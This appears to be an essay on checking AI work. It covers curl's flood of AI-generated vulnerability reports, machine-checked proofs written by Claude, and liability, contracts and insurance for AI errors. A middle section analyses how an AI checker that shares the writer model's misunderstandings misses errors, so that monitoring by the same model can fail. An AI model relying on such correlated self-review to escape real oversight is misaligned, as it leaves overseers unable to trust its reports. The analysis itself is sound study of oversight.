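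curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called that move a mistake and reversed it within a month. The bounty did not return, and curl's current policy says that the project never offers rewards.

False reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Ending the bounty may have helped, but better AI models probably did more. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described the same change in their own projects. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rules at the same time.

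The reports that replaced them are harder to deal with. On one Thursday in May, the team received 18 in 24 hours, which Stenberg compares to two months' worth in 2024 (*Daniel's week*, 18 May 2026). Most now describe a real fault, so the team can't dismiss them at a glance, and Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take longer to assess. AI is good at finding bugs but weak at judging whether a bug endangers anyone. Many reports involve combinations of curl's options that no real application is likely to use.

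In late October, curl joined a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source code for security flaws. The first email listed 45 alleged vulnerabilities, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the curl team's verdicts on them.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

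At six hours each, the team would have spent 270 hours on the batch, or 54 for each confirmed vulnerability. Spread across all 41 real faults, that is less than 7 hours each, a much better use of time if the ordinary bugs matter. Stenberg doubts that most of them do, because AI tends to find problems that no user has run into. He adds that curl has been raising its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so the low confirmation rate is partly the project's own choice.

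Anthropic ran the scan on its own machines, and the maintainers sorted the results. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending two weeks later.

Maintainers can't realistically ignore the reports. Anthropic had earlier found a high-severity flaw in curl, and Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November 2026 gives this as the reason for joining the scheme. Before this year, the project had last published a high-severity flaw in October 2023. Even trivial vulnerabilities are hard to dismiss, because if curl refuses to catalogue a real one, the CVE programme allows an appeal and someone else can issue the CVE number.

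### Who pays the maintainers

No company owns curl. Businesses that buy support contracts pay for some of its developers, including Stenberg, to work on it full time. He says he typically works 50 hours a week and that nobody counts his hours. He would like more of the companies that use curl to contribute so that the project could hire more people, but he does not expect them to.

Suppose two more maintainers would cost $400,000 a year and 1,000 companies rely on the software. Each company could pay $400 a year, probably far less than it would lose from a serious flaw. But any one company can keep its $400 and get the same fixes if enough of the others pay, so each has a reason to hold back.

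Paying customers do get extra service. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, promised normal service to anyone with a paid contract. In August he spent a week adding a total of 93 security fixes to three older versions of curl, for customers only (Stenberg's newsletter, 23 August 2026). Everyone else can get the fixes by installing the latest version. These extras give companies a reason to pay, but providing them takes up some of the time their money buys.

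Since 26 October, the curl project has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity problems in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help to assess the reports and check the fixes, though he accepts that each report takes as much work as before. The change puts users at risk because attackers can read about a flaw before a fix is available. Stenberg regrets this but sees no way to avoid it while the maintainers are "brought to the brink".

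Maintainers who give up would be hard to replace. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop work on it in April 2027, and Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 16 October 2026 that a skilled new team is unlikely to appear by then. He does not blame AI reports for their decision.

### What filters do to honest newcomers

A project could instead make reporting harder, but a filter strict enough to stop a company with a scanner may also stop a student who has found one real bug.

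Suppose a project took a $25 deposit for each report and returned it only for confirmed vulnerabilities. Anthropic would have lost 40 deposits on its batch, or $1,000, which it would hardly notice. A student with the same odds would lose $22 on average, with no bounty to offset the loss. If the project returned the deposit for any real bug, the student would probably get it back. But Anthropic would then have lost only $100, so the deposit would do little to limit a large volume of mostly true reports.

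A reputation requirement, under which a project accepts reports only from people who have sent good ones before, excludes newcomers unless someone vouches for them. It also favours heavy users of AI, who can build a record fastest.

Requiring a reproduction, a short program that triggers the bug, is fairer. The maintainer runs it, and if nothing happens the report is probably false. Writing a reproduction used to be among the hardest parts of a researcher's work, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". Honest newcomers can therefore meet the requirement more easily, but it no longer limits the number of reports. Maintainers must also still decide whether the bug is dangerous, because a reproduction proves only that it exists.

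curl has chosen mild filters. It asks people to explain their findings briefly in their own words, which could be awkward for someone who relies on AI to write in English. It also limits each contributor to two open proposals for changing the code, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. A beginner rarely has more than two, so the limit mainly affects people who submit in bulk.

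### Proofs that a program can check

Testing, whether by people or AI, usually covers only a tiny share of what a program might do. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input.

A machine-checked proof has three parts. The specification states the property in a formal language, for example that the program never reads outside its own memory. The proof is a series of small logical steps that lead from the program's code to that property. A proof checker, such as the one in the Lean or Rocq system, checks that each step follows the rules and rejects the whole proof if one does not. The reader doesn't need to trust or even understand whoever wrote the proof. A dishonest author or an error-prone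 AI can waste computing time but cannot get a false step past a sound checker.

Writing the proofs used to be the obstacle. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A person who read 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 90 years to read them all, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary.

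In the 1990s, experts took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in 11 days Claude wrote a 13-million-line version that a computer can check.

Comparing the library proofs with seL4 makes them look stronger than they are. The seL4 proof shows that the system behaves as a detailed specification says it should, while the library proofs cover much less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and show that each program exits normally without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A library could pass and still return the wrong answer every time. Even so, attackers commonly use memory errors to break into software, and testing had for years missed some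 of the bugs that Claude found.

### What still needs an expert

A proof checker does not test whether the specification is what people want. Suppose a programmer needs a function to sort a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the checker would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This gap is easy to spot for a sorting function, but harder to spot in the specification of a payment system, which might run to hundreds of pages.

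Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the assumptions and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the *EconCSLib* project ran into the same bottleneck.

How much work remains depends on how easily someone can state the goal. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in a sentence, so a mathematician only has to compare that sentence and its definitions with the formal version. For the 123 libraries, Anthropic and Theorem started from tests that programmers had already written and turned them into specifications. A published standard can serve the same purpose. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib,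 a compression tool, follows its official standard. In each case, experts had already done much of the specification work.

The model of the computer can be wrong too. The library proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, but many ordinary computers use x86 processors, which run different machine code and are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers an entire x86 program as it runs on Linux. Leip's team combined frontier AI models with "expert human guidance", so the work still took experts' time.

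A proof that curl never crashes could prevent some reports. It would not settle whether a strange combination of options counts as a vulnerability, because the maintainers have never written down the right behaviour for every combination and could hardly do so. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks an unwritten rule without crashing. Automated tools rarely detect them. AI models can find some, but someone then has to decide whether the developers intended the rule that the model inferred.

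### When AI checks AI without a mechanical test

If AI could make that decision reliably, human checking would not be the lasting constraint that Catalini and colleagues expect. The curl project already uses AI to review proposed code changes, but Stenberg (2026) says in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that these reviews supplement human reviews rather than replace them.

Research proposals are harder to check because nobody can run one to see whether it works. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs, and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77% for people.

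With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have been little better than guessing. The human figure is also an estimate, and it implies that qualified people would disagree with the labels almost a quarter of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. A score slightly below chance could be bad luck, but the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better at other things. An audit of a whole company involves many such judgements.

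Even an AI checker that scores well on its own may add little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI writer. Suppose the writer makes an error in 10% of its outputs and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the checker misses every kind of error at that rate, 1% of outputs contain an uncaught error. Suppose instead that half of the writer's errors come from a flaw the checker shares, and that the checker misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It then misses half of all errors, and 5% of outputs contain an uncaught one.

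Repeating the check does not solve the problem.

| Checks by the same AI model | Uncaught errors if misses are independent | Uncaught errors if half come from a shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of outputs | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3.7% |

Nobody has measured how often real models make the same mistakes in work like curl's, but there are hints that they do. Stenberg's slides list duplicate reports as a problem, because several people run the same tools and find the same bugs. Tools that find the same bugs probably also overlook the same ones. The one completely wrong finding in Anthropic's batch had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A copy of the same model might well have approved that patch in review.

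An ordinary accuracy test can miss this weakness. If researchers plant errors in some documents, the checker in the example catches 90% of them, because planted errors do not come from the writer's misunderstanding. It still catches only half of the errors the writer makes.

A proof checker doesn't share the misunderstandings of the model that wrote the proof, because it applies fixed rules instead of learning from data. Where no such checker exists, a model from another developer may help, though it may have the same misunderstandings if it learned from similar text.

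The surest way to find out whether the AI checker's misses are independent is for an expert to check a random sample of the outputs it has approved. In a sample of 200, the expert would expect to find about 2 errors if the misses are independent and 10 or 11 if half the errors come from a shared misunderstanding. At an hour per output, the sample takes 200 hours, whether the AI goes on to check 2,000 outputs or 200,000. A large company can spread those hours over many outputs, but curl's maintainers would have to fit them around their work on bug reports.

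## Contracts, liability and insurance

curl's licence disclaims all liability, so a company that uses the software cannot make the maintainers pay for a bug they missed. Companies that sell AI offer similar terms to paying customers. The law can override some of these terms and make a developer or deployer pay for harm, which gives it a reason to check. Insurance can spread the cost, but a policy that excludes AI leaves it where it was.

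### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party can then weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents.

Suppose each output of an AI tool has a 1% chance of containing an error that costs an outsider $20,000. The expected harm is $200 per output. If a $50 check catches every error, it saves $150 more than it costs, and a deployer that has to pay for the harm will choose to check.

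The developer is sometimes the cheapest avoider. If it could remove a fault for $1 million and customers rely on the tool for 100,000 outputs, the repair costs only $10 per output. But the developer cannot repair an error that depends on facts only the deployer knows, such as what a client told a lawyer. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asks whether companies that are better able to find and reduce risks should bear more responsibility. The best answer probably depends on the kind of error, which makes it hard to write a single rule.

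The person who receives the output is rarely the party that can prevent harm from errors at the lowest cost. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. A Canadian tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

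### When the deployer has only $3,000

Air Canada could easily pay, but some responsible parties cannot. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when a party cannot pay in full. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because a court cannot collect more. Such a "judgment proof" party has too little reason to take care.

The table applies this reasoning to the $50 check.

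| Deployer's assets | Expected damages if it skips the check | What it does | Expected harm without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $30 | Skips the check | $170 |
| $5,000 | $50 | Gains nothing either way | Up to $150 |
| $10,000 | $100 | Checks | None |
| $20,000 | $200 | Checks | None |

The deployer with $3,000 saves $50 by skipping the check and expects to pay $30 in damages, so its expected gain is $20. The other $170 in expected damages is part of what Catalini and colleagues call the external cost of unchecked use.

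A deployer with many outputs needs far more than $5,000 before checking makes financial sense. Checking 1,000 outputs costs $50,000, while leaving them unchecked would let through about ten errors, causing about $200,000 of harm. A deployer with $40,000 can lose only $40,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $50,000 checking them all unless it also values its reputation or future business.

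Limited assets can also lead a company to use AI when it should not. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the harm however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Suppose the check catches only 80% of errors. Under strict liability, a deployer that checks still has to pay for the errors it misses, so checking is worthwhile only if it has at least $6,250 in assets. Under negligence, checking removes its liability altogether, so $5,000 is enough.

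A later paper, also called *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argued in response that strict liability leads to more care if the care requires money instead of effort. One reason is that a company facing bankruptcy is spending money that would partly have gone to its victims. With a 1% chance of error, this effect lowers the strict liability threshold in the example only from $6,250 to about $6,240.

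Even a rich deployer may skip the check if its victims seldom sue, as when job applicants never learn that software scored them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If only one victim in five brought a claim, the deployer would expect to pay $40 per output, which is less than the check costs.

A company might also hand risky work to a contractor with few assets. According to the abstract of *Liability and organizational choice*, a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care and may cause enough extra liability to outweigh the savings. A hospital that remains responsible to its patients could therefore lose more than it saves by using a cheap AI vendor with few assets.

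### What vendors promise their customers

Vendors' standard terms put most of the checking on the customer. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms required users to evaluate outputs for accuracy before using or sharing them, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms warned users not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them. Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of Copilot described it as being for entertainment.

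The same terms limited what a customer could recover. OpenAI's limit was $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms counted only six months of payments. A lawyer who paid OpenAI $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, or 1.2% of a $20,000 loss. Liability caps leave a rich vendor with much the same weak incentive to prevent errors as a company with few assets. The vendor still wants to keep its customers, but they can complain only about errors they notice.

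Vendors offer some protection, mainly against copyright claims. Anthropic, for example, promised in its commercial terms to defend business customers against claims that an output infringed someone's intellectual property, a risk that a vendor can judge across all its customers. It made no similar promise about a wrong diagnosis or a misread contract. OpenAI's consumer terms required business users to cover the company's costs if a third party sued it over their use of the service.

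Researchers have found similar terms across the industry. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Lilian Edwards and colleagues, 2024) compared many providers' terms and concluded that the providers presented themselves as neutral platforms, although their systems generate the content. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Olga Mack, 2025) reported that in a sample from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, but only 38% capped the customer's.

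Standard terms do not show what large customers negotiate privately. A hospital group that spends millions can ask for a higher liability cap, a promise about accuracy, or access for testing. A lawyer with a $20 subscription can only accept the terms or choose another vendor, whose terms probably cap liability too. Bar associations and hospital purchasing groups could bargain for many small customers at once.

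Some laws limit these clauses. In the UK, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a court can reject other unreasonable limits in its standard terms. But challenging a cap means going to court, which may cost more than a small customer has lost.

Even a generous contract cannot always transfer responsibility. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) predict that companies will buy an AI capability as a separate component when its output is cheap to verify and someone else can take responsibility for it. Extracting data from documents may meet these conditions, but an auditor's signature does not. When a service combines both kinds of work, as legal services do, they expect a company to buy the drafting from outside and keep control of what it files. They illustrate their theory but do not test it, though it is consistent with the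 courts' practice of holding the signing lawyer responsible.

### European product liability

A person harmed by a product usually has no contract with its developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some of these people a direct claim against the developer. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by then.

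The directive treats software, including AI, as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product takes on liability for its defects.

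Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Harm from a faulty AI system | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after software misreads a scan | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Destruction of someone's private files | Yes |
| A company's lost profits | No |
| Money lost through bad financial advice | No, if there is no other damage |
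| Discrimination by hiring software | No |

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence clearly. This could spare a patient's expert some of the work that Pickett's expert faced with TrueAllele, though the directive applies to compensation claims, not criminal trials.

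The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good test records.

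A breach of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules could probably support a presumption of defectiveness, which would help claimants, but those rules have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest.

A manufacturer cannot use contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the directive. It must pay in full even if someone else, such as a hospital that ignored a warning, contributed to the harm. It can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital, and a contract may set how much. A small hospital that signed the vendor's standard terms could therefore bear part of the cost.

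The directive gives small software companies some protection. If a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product, the two can agree that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement for a defect in the software. But the injured person can still sue the small company directly.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the harms that the directive leaves out. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's or deployer's fault had caused the harmful output. An applicant suing over a biased hiring tool could have used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement, so for now such an applicant has to rely on national law and existing rules against discrimination.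 In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the renewed calls for legislation.

### Proposed liability rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so most claims depend on state law or older federal statutes. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, vendors will have more reason to test their own tools. New York City's law instead makes employers responsible for having hiring tools audited.

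The most ambitious proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives outlined in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum that states could exceed, with measures including safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reports.

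*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

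The liability rule seems to fit an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits most of the cases in earlier sections, where a person relied on a wrong output, such as an invented citation or a missed case of sepsis. It could be hard to call such an error an action by the model against a third party. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

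The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts the current budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI, at $15 million. A team of 30 evaluators would cost about $14 million a year, leaving almost nothing for CAISI's other work. A draft bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year, enough for about 215 people at the same cost per person, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

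The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a frontier developer's policy blueprint, argues that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. It also criticises the blueprint for reducing liability for severe harm to a single principle, because liability would create consequences for a developer that breaches its other duties.

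Other bills would change only liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act would instead shield developers from many civil claims if they disclosed certain information about their models, and would leave professionals such as doctors and lawyers responsible for how they use AI. That could make sense for a large law firm that can act on the disclosures, but a lawyer who cannot afford a research subscription would have the same responsibility without the means to check the AI's output.

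### What insurers check

Insurance could help when the deployer has only $3,000 to pay for a $20,000 loss. If an insurer covers the full loss, the victim gets paid. If it charges $200 to insure an unchecked output and almost nothing to insure a checked one, the deployer also has a reason to spend $50 on the check.

But a deployer with few assets has little reason to buy this insurance. In the example, 85% of the premium would cover losses that the deployer would never have to pay. The law could make insurance compulsory, as it often does for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it, but weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. A deployer with $10,000 would check if it were uninsured. If it had to buy a policy with the same premium whether it checked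 or not, it could save $50 by not checking.

The law could instead require deployers to hold minimum assets. A requirement of $5,000 would be just enough in the example with one output, but it would exclude the deployer with $3,000, even if that deployer was careful.

Some insurers have sought to exclude AI risks from their cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management liability cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to use such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply them.

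An AI exclusion in a liability policy can leave a firm that uses AI judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay what a court awards. Suppose a firm with $3,000 in assets has a $1 million liability policy that would cover a $20,000 AI error. If the policy excludes AI at the next renewal, the victim of such an error can collect only $3,000. The firm may not notice the change until someone makes a claim.

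Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, and some of them check the systems they insure. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and examines a system's test results before setting a price. In 2025 Armilla, a company that evaluates AI models, began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy can pay out if a model's performance falls well below the level Armilla measured at the start. The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors, combines insurance with a technical standard and audits of AI agents.

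These insurers mostly validate systems rather than check individual outputs. This is easier because, as Shavell explained in 1986, an insurer can verify that a client has installed a safety device more cheaply than it can monitor how people behave. An insurer could confirm that a law firm's software looks up every citation, but would struggle to tell whether a lawyer had read the cases. Hydari and Muzaffar describe another obstacle they call "rule debt". When staff put an organisation's rules into instructions for an AI agent, those rules may have no owner, test record or history of changes. An insurer would then have little evidence of how the organisation controls its AI.

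Inspection also has a fixed cost. If inspecting a deployer costs $5,000, that adds $5 per output for a company that produces 1,000 outputs a year and $250 for one that produces 20. The $250 is more than the expected harm from an unchecked output. An insurer would probably charge a small deployer an average price or refuse to cover it. The insurer could do better by inspecting a widely used tool once and offering a discount to everyone who used the tool in an approved way.

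### The case against strict liability

Strict liability can lead deployers to choose a worse alternative to AI, although it appeals to many supporters of AI regulation because the victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Suppose an AI tool costs $20 per job and makes a $20,000 error in 1% of jobs, while a person costs $100 and makes the same error in 2%. No check would catch either's errors. Including the harm from errors, the AI costs $220 per job on average and the person $500. If the AI's price has to cover every error but the person pays only for carelessness, the deployer compares $220 with $100 and chooses the person, which doubles the number of errors.

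Holding the developer strictly liable can also lead the deployer to check less. A clinician who knows the patient may be able to spot an error in seconds, but has less reason to look if the developer will pay for any harm. The law can correct this by making a careless deployer reimburse the developer, but that adds a second dispute between the two.

In a survey of accident liability, Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the time of the people involved and the running of the courts among the costs of the liability system. Someone who has lost $500 will seldom hire a lawyer at $300 an hour, whatever the liability rule. When an AI system causes many small losses, a regulator that tests it once may do more good than lawsuits, at lower cost, if it has someone who can run the test.

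Developers may respond to liability by leaving a market, particularly small developers that cannot spread a large payment over many sales. NTIA asks how liability rules can avoid stifling genuine research, and whether companies that do trustworthy work should get some protection. A safe harbour for developers that meet a testing standard would help, but it would give them less reason to look for faults the standard missed.

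Negligence also has a serious weakness, which is that a court has to decide how much testing was reasonable. It can judge the testing of a car's brakes against established engineering practice, but, as Cotra says, there are no settled methods for measuring some of the most serious risks of frontier AI. A claimant would have to pay experts to argue about what the developer should have done. Strict liability avoids that argument and leaves the choice of tests to the developer, which knows the most about the system.

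Strict liability therefore makes most sense for a developer that can afford to pay damages and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. Negligence suits a deployer better when its main task is to review outputs, because a court can judge whether its checks were reasonable. Neither rule gives a company enough incentive to take care when the possible harm exceeds its assets and insurance cover combined. Even a wealthy AI developer, like Shavell's electricity company, could cause more damage than it could pay for, which is the strongest reason to have evaluators test its models before release.
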